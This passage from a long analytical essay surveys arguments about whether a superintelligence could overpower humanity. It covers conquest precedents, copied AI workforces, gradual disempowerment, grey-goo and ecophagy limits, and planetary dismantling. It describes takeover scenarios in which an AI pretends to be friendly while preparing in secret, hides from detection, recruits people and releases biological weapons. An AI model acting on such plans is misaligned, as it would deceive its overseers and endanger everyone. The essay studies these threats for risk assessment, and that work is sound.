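Sandberg also had a more general reason to doubt that a small group could leave everyone else behind. As knowledge grows, each new product needs specialists from more fields. He guessed that the size of the smallest group that could keep developing indefinitely lay "somewhere between the entire world economy and the population of a small nation". AI could change this estimate considerably. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly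 and exactly. A project with one AI that had mastered a field could have thousands of these specialists by the next day, although it would still need factories and raw materials.

### Whether a superintelligence would seek dominance

Nielsen had doubts about whether a superintelligence would win a contest with humans and whether it would want to. He defined a "Dominant AI" as one that seizes control of all the areas in which humans consider their own dominance important. A superintelligence might want something that humans don't use, and would then have little reason to compete with them.

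His example was that either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition. Vinge liked the comparison, agreed that bacteria "really are undominated", and suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He added the unhappy thought that second- and third-rate superhumans might remain stuck on Earth.

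Bacteria are good evidence that intelligence doesn't always defeat numbers. They have no intelligence, but they multiply quickly and live almost everywhere, and some strains have evolved resistance to the drugs that humans designed to kill them. The only two infectious diseases that people have eradicated, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest, were both caused by viruses. But people have never tried to kill all bacteria and would die if they succeeded, since soil, crops and digestion depend on them. Humans would also be in a worse position against a superintelligence than bacteria are against humans, because humans are large, few and slow to reproduce, and can't live inside a superintelligence's machinery. The survival of bacteria as a group also doesn't protect individual bacteria, which people kill by the billions whenever they clean a kitchen.

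Bostrom and Brown argued about motive in March 1999. Brown couldn't see a superintelligence "being concerned about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms", and expected it to invent its own ethics. Bostrom replied that everyone could die if it would be even slightly better off with the atoms in human bodies, unless people had been wise enough to make it ethical. His argument assumes that the superintelligence cares about small gains and attaches no value at all to people, since even a slight preference for leaving them alone might outweigh a slight benefit. It doesn't require the superintelligence to hate people or want to rule.

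Competition might produce dominance even if most superintelligences didn't want it. In an SL4 thread of January 2004, the computer scientist Perry Metzger argued that selection operates wherever several actors compete for limited resources and pass on their characteristics. Superintelligences that expanded would therefore outnumber the contented ones. Yudkowsky objected that selection also needs frequent deaths to free up resources. Metzger expected deaths to continue, "especially when less prepared entities meet more prepared ones".

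### Small armies and missing knights

Small forces have sometimes conquered much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men while an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. In the essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that these conquests show that a fairly small advantage in technology and experience can let a tiny group take over a region with far greater resources.

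The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs and Incas they defeated, but they had steel, horses, ships and more knowledge of conquest. They were also lucky, because the Incas had just fought a civil war and smallpox killed a great many Aztecs in 1520. Cortés fled the Aztec capital that year after heavy losses and took it only when he returned with tens of thousands of Indigenous allies. So greater resources won in Mexico, once Cortés had persuaded the people who held them to join him. A superintelligence might also recruit people, which is a reason not to assume that all of humanity's resources would be used against it.

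These cases are also the ones people remember. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. In Chile, the Mapuche learned to use horses, changed their tactics and drove the Spanish out of the southern towns after 1598. They kept most of that territory for more than two and a half centuries. An advantage in knowledge shrinks if the other side has time to learn. A side that is better at learning might instead extend its lead, but no human conquest has tested this.

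Chess allows a cleaner test because one side can start without a piece, which makes the difference in resources exact. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon won a match 5–1 against the engine Komodo, which started each game without one of its knights. Programmers later trained a version of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, specifically for this handicap. It avoids exchanges that would simplify the game and sets problems that humans find difficult. By 2025 it was beating strong grandmasters at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost most of his games against it.

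These games support Brown up to a point. A better player can overcome a larger handicap, and does so more easily when the opponent has little time. But in chess, Brown's curve flattens out. The required advantage stops growing once the slower side is good enough to use it. A grandmaster with an extra queen and several hours to think should beat any engine, even a perfect one, because no move can save the engine against competent play.

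It is uncertain whether the world is like chess in this respect, but greater resources probably give less protection against a more intelligent opponent in the world than they do in chess. Chess players see the whole board, and an engine can't recruit its opponent's pieces or invent new ones. An AI in the world could recruit people, hide its actions and develop technology that its opponents had never heard of.

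### From superior minds to decisive leads

Later researchers stopped looking for a general law relating intelligence to resources and asked how large a lead would be decisive. Shulman (2011) warned that a lead in AI "may translate into overwhelming military advantage", which would give states a reason to race. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom developed the idea by defining a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead large enough for its owner to achieve complete world domination.

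He also divided general intelligence into six "cognitive superpowers". In notes for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), the researcher Katja Grace lists them as improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, a much higher standard than being cleverer than any one person. Bostrom allows that an AI may start with very uneven skills, but one that is excellent at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked, which partly answers Sandberg's complaint about lopsided minds.

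In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build a seed AI, which takes over its own improvement, prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts openly. Most of the contest takes place before people know about it, much as Brown had imagined. Bostrom also answered Sandberg's condition about willingness. He thought human leaders with a decisive advantage often hold back because they are uncertain, fear what they could lose or can't keep their own side united, and that these restraints might not apply to an AI.

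The concept's weakness is that it defines a lead as decisive if it would let its owner win, so no one can use the definition to judge in advance whether a six-month lead is enough. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, disputed a premise behind the concept. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase earlier in animal evolution had no such effect. He asked whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no control over what mice do.

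Another participant in the reading group imagined an AI that traded shares so well that it acquired trillions of dollars. Someone answered that people would close the stock markets rather than allow this, and would require buyers to sign for shares in person, on paper. Money is a resource only while other people accept it. This supports More's view, but the remedy works only if people notice in time and can bear the cost of closing the markets.

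### Many services or many copies

Drexler, whose ideas about nanotechnology were part of the original argument, questioned in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) whether there would be a single mind to resist. He expected AI to develop as a large set of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. Some services would help design better ones, so progress could be very fast without any single agent improving itself. By the time anyone built a superintelligent agent with goals of its own, people would already have superhuman services for research, planning and defence, so they would no longer be the slow side in Brown's formula.

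Drexler didn't deny that people could build such agents. The usual objection is that people will want to build them, because an assistant that plans and acts by itself saves more work than one that needs instructions at every step. Companies now sell agents like this. His picture also requires that the services don't act together against their users, which is harder to ensure when most of them are copies of a few models.

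Copying matters even more in an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the research funder Open Philanthropy. In *most important century consolidated*, on Cold Takes, he had argued that being able to copy minds could lead to an explosion in productivity. In "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022), he applied the idea to conflict. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If the copies shared a goal that conflicted with human interests, they could earn money, acquire more computers and find human allies. He thought they might win even if they were no more intelligent than people.

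This removes Brown's sixth condition from the argument. If the gap is zero, the formula gives R = 1, and the side with more resources wins whatever b is. Karnofsky claims that the AIs could become that side. That depends on whether the copies would cooperate with one another and whether people let them keep the computers for long enough, since at the start every copy would run in a building that humans own and supply with electricity. His estimate assumed a very expensive training run, and the number of copies could be far smaller if running a human-level AI costs more than he thought.

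### Losing control without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, also describes a scenario without a conflict. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, people can lose influence without anyone seizing power. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens content, much as some governments that live on oil money have little reason to listen to voters. The losses also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer depend on human workers can lobby for laws that make human workers matter less.

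Max More had expected the same institutions to slow a superintelligence to their own pace. Kulveit and colleagues accept the slow pace but still expect people to lose control, because the institutions themselves come to depend on AI. Humans may nominally hold greater resources until quite late, as shareholders and voters, but the people and systems managing those resources may no longer need to follow their wishes.

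Critics can reply that an AI that does what its user wants would warn the user about this and help prevent it. If everyone had such an assistant, people might defend their interests better than they do now. The paper responds by applying Vinge's argument about competition to the handover of work to systems that may be no more intelligent than the people they replace. A company that keeps humans in jobs AI does better will lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both owners can see where this leads.

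## Whether molecular machines could overrun a planet

An AI that could outwit everyone would still need machines or people to dig, build and fight for it. If it had only computers, it would have to hire people, order parts from their factories and use their electricity. Molecular nanotechnology would end this dependence, because a superintelligence that controlled one self-copying machine could soon build its own industry.

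In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, Bostrom said he expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology fairly soon. If nanotechnology came first, he expected it to provide the hardware for superintelligence. But he thought a superintelligence without nanotechnology could not turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, although it might still change important parts of the world very quickly.

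Yudkowsky's August 1999 claim that it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic" relied on nanotechnology. In his scenario, a seed AI would get its computing power from the worldwide network and use the Zyvex laboratory's equipment to act on the physical world. He didn't explain how the AI would use that equipment to make a working replicator, which Zyvex had not built.

### Drexler's arithmetic

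In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler estimated how long a replicator would take to copy itself. He calculated that its robot arms, tape reader, chemical processors and simple computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms in total, and rounded this up to a billion to be safe. An arm that places a million atoms per second would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle reprint the passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

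A single machine could make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies make copies too, so the population doubles 36 times and passes 68 billion. If a replicator of a billion atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, the total grows like this:

| Total mass | Doublings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 milligram | 36 | 10 hours |
| 1 tonne | 65 | 18 hours |
| All living things on Earth | 108 | 30 hours |
| The Earth | 138 | 38 hours |

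Nanotechnology can't build anything large unless the machines copy themselves or are made in enormous numbers some other way. One assembler working at Drexler's speed would need about 19 billion years to make 12 grams of diamond. Faster machines don't always multiply faster. J. Storrs Hall points out in *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* that if a second arm doubles a replicator's speed but also doubles its complexity, the population grows no faster than before. Specialised parts, as on an assembly line, can help.

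Drexler imagined his replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals and knew that growth would stop when the chemicals ran out. Outside the bottle, the machines would have to find their own energy and raw materials, shed waste heat and travel. Drexler still warned that tough replicators might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a danger that became known as grey goo. According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, the idea took up only two paragraphs and a footnote in his book.

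### Freitas's limits

In April 2000, the month Wired published Joy's article, Freitas, who worked at Zyvex, estimated how quickly replicators could consume the biosphere, a process he called "ecophagy" (Freitas 2000, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*). He started with the smallest machine he thought could do it, about 70 million atoms, and assumed it could copy itself in 100 seconds. With no other limits, its descendants would convert all the carbon in living things in about two hours. He then calculated how much each physical limit would slow them down.

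Energy limits which materials the machines can consume. The nanorobot designs of the time needed at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre, while natural radioactivity in rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt. Plants and animals contain both carbon and fuel, so Freitas expected replicators to consume the biosphere and leave most of the rock.

Raw materials could also be scarce. Published designs contained several per cent sulphur, which is rare in living things and in rock. A machine that had to wait for sulphur might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, although a better design might avoid much of the delay.

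Transport would matter if the machines started in one place. At the average speed of the wind, they would need about a month to reach the rest of the world. With a million evenly spaced starting points, they would need only 40 minutes, but someone would first have to deliver machines to all of those points.

Freitas found that heat was usually the strictest limit. He assumed that building a kilogram of replicator would release about 100 megajoules, roughly as much as burning three litres of petrol. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space. The minimum time for the last doubling is therefore:

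time = heat released ÷ (heat radiated at the new temperature − heat received from the Sun)

At an average surface temperature of 27°C, the Earth would radiate about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts more than it received. The last doubling, which would convert the rest of the biosphere, would release about 5 × 10²³ joules and so take 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months. Heat would also slow some earlier doublings, which together would take about as long again, and Freitas put the total at roughly seven months. If the machines warmed the planet by only 4°C, which he considered close to the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months. The 20-month figure appears to cover only the last doubling. By the rule he used for the seven-month case, the whole process would take more than three years.

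Heat offers less protection early on. In the seven-month case, it doesn't slow the machines until they together weigh 50 million tonnes. By Freitas's formula, they could reach that mass in under two hours if they were already spread around the world. Machines that multiplied slowly enough to avoid heating the planet would have to outpace the regrowth of plants. Freitas estimated that this would require destroying between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter every year.

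Freitas's most alarming case was "gray dust", airborne machines that would run on sunlight and be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen taken from the air. If nothing slowed their spread, machines about half a micrometre across could block 1 per cent of the sunlight in less than two days, and nearly all of it about three and a half hours later. He proposed launching 88 kilograms of defensive robots from each of a million sites to sweep the air with microscopic nets, which would take about a day per sweep. He thought the robots could still catch up, because the dust machines would stop multiplying exponentially once they shaded one another.

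He recommended infrared satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots, research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves.

### Detection and defence

Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, was not convinced that early detection would solve the problem. He mocked the idea of replicators trying to stay hidden for 20 months while they ate the biosphere ("Hey, we just lost New York"). He also pointed out that the estimate depended heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, and Finney concluded that the biosphere could then be consumed in minutes. That estimate is too short, since Freitas's figures give nearly three hours for the last doubling alone at that efficiency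 and 27°C.

Finney had a better objection to the proposed defence. Freitas suggested about 10²¹ microscopic monitors that would visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, while the attackers he assumed wasted more energy than green plants do. Finney expected people to be able to build dangerous replicators long before they could build such a defence.

Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, replied that a machine could not be both fast and efficient. Chemistry that wastes very little energy has to run slowly, so a replicator that kept cool would take longer to spread. He also thought destroying a complex machine, for example with a beam of neutrons, was much easier than building one. When he first read the paper, he thought 20 months was so short that everyone was doomed. He later decided it was ample time if people had prepared defences beforehand. If they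 hadn't, he thought the difference between seven and 20 months would hardly matter.

Yudkowsky sided with Finney. He expected the first nanotechnological weapons to be jet fighters made of diamond-like material, followed by mass-produced nuclear weapons, so people would have to survive an arms race before they had to worry about grey goo. He also doubted that nets would catch military replicators, because if sentries could detect the replicators, the replicators might detect the sentries and hide. This is a strong objection to Freitas's defences, particularly if a superintelligence designs the attack. It doesn't affect Freitas's heat calculation, which applies to any machine that releases the same amount of energy.

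Four years later, Freitas and Merkle still thought that effective defences were possible, but wrote that these "will require significant effort to develop and deploy". They also opposed a ban on research, for much the same practical reasons as More.

### Bradbury's argument against a sudden takeoff

Bradbury (2002) applied Freitas's reasoning to AI and argued that people would notice the heat from a concentrated AI and could then attack it. He described an AI that had already used every available computer and had to build new ones faster than people could unplug the old ones. He wondered whether 4,000 American and Russian nuclear weapons would be enough to sterilise a rapidly growing AI.

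Another subscriber, Lee Corbin, thought the people who had raised the AI would almost surely cooperate with it, as long as they believed it had not "gone off the rails". He expected them to notice the heat and keep paying for the electricity. Bradbury accepted that people needed some way to know whether an AI could be constrained, and wanted careful open-source review of concentrated AIs.

Corbin's objection matters more now. Companies build data centres that draw as much power as a city, with the approval of local officials, so heat can show where an AI may be running but not whether it is dangerous. A dangerous AI might also need much less power. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If AI were equally efficient, a million human-level minds would need only 20 megawatts, which is ordinary for a large data centre.

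Bradbury thought an AI could hide in other people's computers and put its machines inside the planet's bacteria. It could also grow out of reach in space, since someone would only have to land one nanorobot on a near-Earth asteroid and have it turn the rock into computers. The AI on Earth could then send better designs to the asteroid by radio or laser. He doubted that existing launch procedures offered any significant protection against this.

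He estimated that a "1 km" asteroid contained enough material for about 4 × 10²⁰ human brains' worth of computing, before allowing for power and cooling. The volume he used is that of a sphere with a radius of one kilometre, so an asteroid one kilometre across would provide an eighth as much, still the equivalent of more than six billion brains for every person alive.

### Whether anyone could build the machines

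All these calculations assume that assemblers are possible. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, denied this in *Scientific American* in 2001. The encyclopedia article *Molecular assembler* names his two main objections as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". An assembler would have to control several atoms at once in a space about a nanometre across, and Smalley argued that its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would not fit. He also thought the atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off in the right place.

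Drexler and seven colleagues replied that year that an assembler would not need a finger for every atom. It could press one reactive molecule against the right spot on a surface and let ordinary chemistry complete the reaction. They pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells from instructions, as proof that molecular machines can assemble things precisely.

Chemical & Engineering News published a further exchange between Drexler and Smalley in December 2003. Smalley agreed that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but said they need water and asked how machines like them could make steel or silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would use neither water nor enzymes. Machines would hold the reacting molecules in position and bring them together mechanically. Smalley thought this did not describe real chemistry, and accused Drexler of frightening children with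 a danger that could not exist.

Smalley had shown that some simple pictures of an assembler were wrong, but not that every design would fail. Drexler had shown that his machines didn't obviously violate the laws of physics, but he hadn't shown how to build one. In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson later praised Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* and judged that "little in there is likely to be very wrong". The US National Research Council was more cautious, concluding in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such manufacturing systems would perform (reproduced in A Medley of Potpourri's *K. Eric Drexler*, 2018).

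A superintelligence might find a design that chemists had missed, but the design would still have to be chemically possible. Bacteria show that self-copying molecular machines can exist, but they have never turned the whole biosphere into copies of themselves.

### From replicators to factories

Drexler revised his account of the danger in 2004 in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper with Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They argued that people could manufacture things with molecular precision without building any free-living replicators. A stationary factory that used prepared chemicals and could not forage would be simpler and more efficient than such replicators. Drexler had described a factory of this kind in 1992. Its smallest machines join molecules into blocks, and larger machines join the blocks into products. Freitas and Merkle report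 his calculation that if each part contained a thousand smaller ones, building a car from molecules would take only ten levels of assembly. The Foresight Institute describes a desktop version that could make a laptop with a billion processors.

A runaway replicator would have to find food, digest many kinds of material and protect itself, and a factory needs none of these abilities. Like Freitas before them, Phoenix and Drexler therefore thought nobody would build such a replicator by accident. They wanted to prohibit anything that resembled a dangerous replicator, but considered an arms race with new weapons a greater threat. Drexler said in the same year that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". By 2013, according to Fourmilab, he had also given up the word "nanotechnology" in favour of "atomically precise manufacturing".

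This makes an accident much less likely, but the claim about superintelligence never depended on one. An AI could use a factory to make replicators. A safeguard called the broadcast architecture has a similar weakness. The machines receive their instructions from an outside computer and stop copying themselves when someone disconnects it. This works only if the AI does not control the computer.

### Biology and robots

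Yudkowsky still used nanotechnology in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), but started it from biology. In his scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order and persuades someone to mix the products. The proteins form a simple factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that multiply using sunlight and elements from the air. They resemble Freitas's gray dust. Yudkowsky imagined them hiding in people's blood and killing everyone at the same moment, so they would not need to darken the sky or consume the biosphere. Researchers have since used AI to design many new proteins, but nobody has made a set that assembles into a general-purpose factory.

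Other writers describe similar threats without nanotechnology. Viruses and bacteria already copy themselves, so the concern about them doesn't depend on whether Drexler or Smalley was right. Satellites also wouldn't be able to detect them by their heat. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Immune systems and predators might fail to recognise them. The scientists thought nobody could make such bacteria for at least a decade.

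A pathogen can't do the jobs of the people it kills, so an AI that killed everyone while it still depended on human engineers would soon lose its electricity. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the AI therefore helps people build a large robot economy and releases biological weapons only when it no longer needs people.

### How fast automated industry could double

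The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9 per cent more than the year before. At that rate their number doubles every eight years, and people still do most of the work of making them. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought estimated that if AI could do all the thinking, it would raise physical output about tenfold within a few years just by directing human workers better. Robot factories that needed no people could then double about once a year with existing physical technology. Eventually, they thought, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

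Doubling in a year is fast for an industry but more than 30,000 times slower than Drexler's replicator. At that rate, it would take ten years to go from ten million robots to ten billion. Doubling every year would also require very productive factories. Suppose that an economy's buildings and machines are worth three years of its output, and that 8 per cent of them wear out each year. If the economy used everything it produced to build more of them, it would grow by about 25 per cent a year and double in roughly three years. To double in one year, the equipment would have to produce its own value in less than a year. No economy has come close to this, though robots that worked all night under expert supervision might manage it.

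The slowest necessary part also limits the whole system, just as sulphur limited Freitas's replicators. If robots can double every year but a chip factory takes three years to build, robot makers will eventually run out of chips. Economic models can make the change look easier because they often treat different kinds of production as substitutes. For example, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated a singularity in economic growth, but their result doesn't show that anyone could build enough mines, power stations and chip factories in time.

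Waste heat would become a problem for industry too. People use about 20 trillion watts of power. If this doubled every year, it would take nine years to reach the level at which Freitas's replicators would warm the planet by 4°C. Solar power would postpone the problem, since much of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. A robot industry growing at that speed would be visible for years before it covered much of the planet, but Corbin's objection applies here too, because the industry's owners might be making too much money to want to stop it.

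## Whether planets, solar systems or physics set limits

A robot industry confined to Earth would eventually run short of sunlight and ways to shed heat. But Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light and contains about 0.2 per cent of the planets' total mass. Several people on the Extropians list therefore expected a superintelligence to take whole planets apart and build computers around the Sun.

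### Jupiter brains and Matrioshka brains

Early transhumanists called a computer the size of a planet a "Jupiter brain", a term that Perry Metzger probably coined. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) worked out what would limit such a machine. He assumed that physics constrains intelligent beings "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology", so his limits apply even to a mind whose goals nobody can guess.

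Gravity limits the size of a Jupiter brain. A solid ball of diamond with a radius of more than about 9,760 kilometres would crush its own chemical bonds. Jupiter's radius is seven times that, so a solid Jupiter brain would have to be much less dense than diamond. Denser matter could store more information, but nobody knows whether it would work. Sandberg gave about 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre for molecular memory, and at most 10⁴⁰ for neutron-star matter, if it can form stable structures.

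Delay is a problem too, because light takes nearly half a second to cross a ball the size of Jupiter. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg compared such delays with the time each part needs for one step. Signals in a human brain take at most about a tenth of a second, and neurons fire up to 100 times a second, so a signal arrives within about ten firings. If the parts of a Jupiter brain took a nanosecond per step, an average signal between parts would take about 240 million steps. The machine would probably work less like one mind than like a civilisation whose members communicate slowly.

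Bradbury (1999), in *Matrioshka Brains*, described a larger structure made of shells of computers, nested around a star like Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each shell after it runs on the heat given off by the one inside it. In the post *Reversible computing & MBrains*, he explained that each shell has to be cooler than the one before, until the last is nearly as cold as the background radiation of space. He wanted every shell as close to the star as it could get without melting, to keep signal delays short.

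A surface at half the temperature radiates only a sixteenth as much heat, so the cooler shells need enormous radiators. Bradbury assumed about a kilogram of radiator per square metre. Radiating away the Sun's whole output at 27°C would then take about two and a half times the mass of Mercury, and at 30 degrees above absolute zero, more than three times the mass of all the planets. The solar system therefore doesn't have enough matter for the coldest shells. But even the innermost shell would have about nineteen trillion times the power that people use today, so the lack of matter would not protect them.

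### Taking a planet apart

Taking a planet apart requires enough energy to lift all its matter out of its own gravity. For a ball of uniform density, this is 3GM²/5R joules, where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. For the Earth, that comes to 2.24 × 10³² joules. Smithsonian Magazine's *Could the Death Star Destroy a Planet* reports almost the same figure from a study of the space station in *Star Wars*. The real Earth would need about a tenth more energy because it has a dense core.

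| Source of power | Watts | Time to supply 2.24 × 10³² joules |
|---|---|---|
| Everything people use now | 2 × 10¹³ | 350 billion years |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 41 million years |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 days |

Published versions of these figures differ. *How to Destroy the Earth in Three Easy Steps* gives a trillion years for human power use, because it assumes people use less power. *My science project* (2005) mistakenly gives two trillion seconds, or about 63,000 years, for sunlight. The post's own figure for sunlight works out to about 40 million years.

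The same post points out that fusing all the hydrogen in the oceans would release enough energy to take the Earth apart more than 200 times. A superintelligence might therefore not need the Sun. But ordinary hydrogen fuses extremely slowly, even at the Sun's centre. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuses much more easily, but fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release less than a tenth of the energy needed to take the Earth apart once.

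Gravity is therefore a large barrier until someone controls the Sun's output. Human power use would have to double about 44 times to equal that output. This would take about a thousand years at 3 per cent annual growth, or 44 years if power use doubled every year, like the robot factories Hadshar and Davidson imagined.

Heat may be a stricter limit than gravity, as it was for Freitas's replicators. In July 1999, Leitl challenged Bradbury's estimate that a superintelligence could dismantle Mercury in 11 days. Overcoming Mercury's gravity takes only about 80 minutes of the Sun's output, but Leitl doubted that the surface could absorb so much power. In *Planetary Dismantlement*, Bradbury (1999) proposed beaming the energy down at a wavelength that receivers convert with 70 to 90 per cent efficiency. Cooling fluid would carry the waste heat up tall diamond stalks to radiators in space. Alternatively,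 the machines could let the planet boil and collect the vapour as it condensed.

Leitl had a good point. To finish in 11 days, the machines would need an average of about half a per cent of the Sun's output. If a tenth of that turned into heat at Mercury's surface, the surface would reach about 14,500 kelvin, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Bradbury's radiators would have to be far larger than the planet, and he suggested a sphere about 20 million kilometres in radius.

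In *Eternity in Six Hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) allowed 31 years for the same job, taking Mercury apart. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman writes that the surface would probably still get too hot for the launching equipment towards the end, when much of the Sun's output would be going to Mercury. The objection seems right, because even the average power over the 31 years would keep the surface hot enough to melt rock if a tenth of it were lost as heat.

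The figure of 6.8 days for the Earth therefore accounts only for the energy needed. If a tenth of that energy became heat and the surface had to stay below 1,500 kelvin, dismantling the planet would take more than 5,000 years without extra radiators. This delay would not help people, who would die long before the surface got that hot. A superintelligence could also leave the Earth intact and block its sunlight with solar collectors.

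Distance would make it harder for a superintelligence to act as a single mind. From Earth, light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, about 8 minutes to the Sun, 4 hours to Neptune and 4.2 years to the nearest other star. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, a reply from Neptune would seem to take more than 900 years. Its outposts would have to make their own decisions, and might come to disagree with it.

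### The solar system's mass and new physics

In March 1999, subscribers discussed whether a superintelligence would bother with planets. Brown thought that moving atoms would be too slow for it. He expected it to leave for somewhere more suitable, perhaps the surface of a neutron star, and concluded that "the odds are in our favor". Clemmensen (1999) answered on 30 March, in *Migrating SI*, that a mind in such a hurry wouldn't waste time travelling. If it wanted a neutron star, it could convert the Sun. If it had to travel, it would take all the mass and energy it could and work out how to divide them between propulsion and computing on the way. Clemmensen treated the mass of the solar system as the total available to it.

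Brown replied the next day that the solar system doesn't contain enough mass to make a neutron star. This is true of neutron stars that form naturally, since a star's core collapses only if it exceeds about 1.4 times the Sun's mass. But physicists think a lighter neutron star would hold together once it existed, so Clemmensen's superintelligence would need a way to compress the Sun but not necessarily more matter.

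Brown also expected new physics to loosen the limits. Physicists know that their best theories are incomplete, so he thought it "unrealistic in the extreme" to assume that a superintelligence would discover nothing it could exploit. He felt safe predicting that a superintelligence would do many things people consider impossible, though he declined to predict any particular "impossible" technology.

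Yudkowsky (1999) was even more hopeful in *TECH: Fractal Tardis Brains*, written after he read a news article that June. He imagined folding Jupiter brains into pockets of space that are larger inside than outside, like the time machine in *Doctor Who*, and then folding the result again. "So much for the black-hole limits on Jupiter Brains", he wrote, though he didn't know whether physics would permit the second fold.

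New physics can also tighten limits, as Nielsen pointed out in his 1998 comment for Hanson. Einstein's relativity made faster-than-light signals look impossible. In 1982, physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy unknown quantum states. In 1998, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so more than nine-tenths of the galaxies in the observable universe are already out of reach, even at the speed of light.

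People on Earth would be in more danger if Clemmensen's assumption were right. A superintelligence confined to known physics would have good reason to use the Sun, whereas one that could escape into new physics might leave it alone.

### Sixteen reasons to leave people alone

Brown's hope that a superintelligence would go elsewhere resembles several of the Zone Barriers that Yudkowsky listed in 1998. His ratings run from "moderate probability" through "low probability", "slightly plausible" and "very slightly plausible" down to "not plausible". The sixteen entries fall into seven groups:

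| Type | Entries and ratings |
|---|---|
| Leaving | It escapes from our universe (moderate); it prefers places with strong tidal forces, such as the edges of black holes (slight) |
| Indifference, restraint or odd goals | It decides that all goals are worthless (moderate); it has arbitrary goals (very slight); it refuses to interfere (not plausible); it finds that the world is already ideal (not plausible) |
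| Bargains and preservation | It reserves some capacity for its creators (low); it keeps people's old selves as running backups (low) |
| Limits on intelligence | A bottleneck stops it (slight); intelligence has a low ceiling (not plausible); thought works only in some regions of space (not plausible) |
| Other powers | We live in a simulation whose owners forbid a Singularity (slight); rival superintelligences block one another (very slight) |
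| Human arrangements | Everyone enhances themselves in step (very slight); whoever controls nanotechnology declares a long pause (very slight) |
| Souls | It uses people for atoms, but their souls survive (very slight) |

Nine of the sixteen entries, counting rival superintelligences, depend on what superintelligences want. These nine include all four that Yudkowsky rated highest. The bottleneck is the most plausible of the entries that limit intelligence, but it would only keep an AI from becoming a superintelligence. Once a superintelligence existed, only a simulation's owners or a rival superintelligence could stop it by force. Yudkowsky suggested that rivals might cancel one another out because stopping an effort is easier than carrying it out.

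Under the bargain, superintelligences everywhere agree to give a quintillionth of their capacity to the species that created them. One species in a quintillion might be able to check how earlier superintelligences behaved before it builds its own, so a good reputation is worth giving up this small share. A quintillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 megawatts, enough to run about 19 million minds as efficient as human brains. Including everyone alive would require computers several hundred times as efficient or a superintelligence that controlled several hundred stars. The bargain also depends on superintelligences caring about those future species' decisions.

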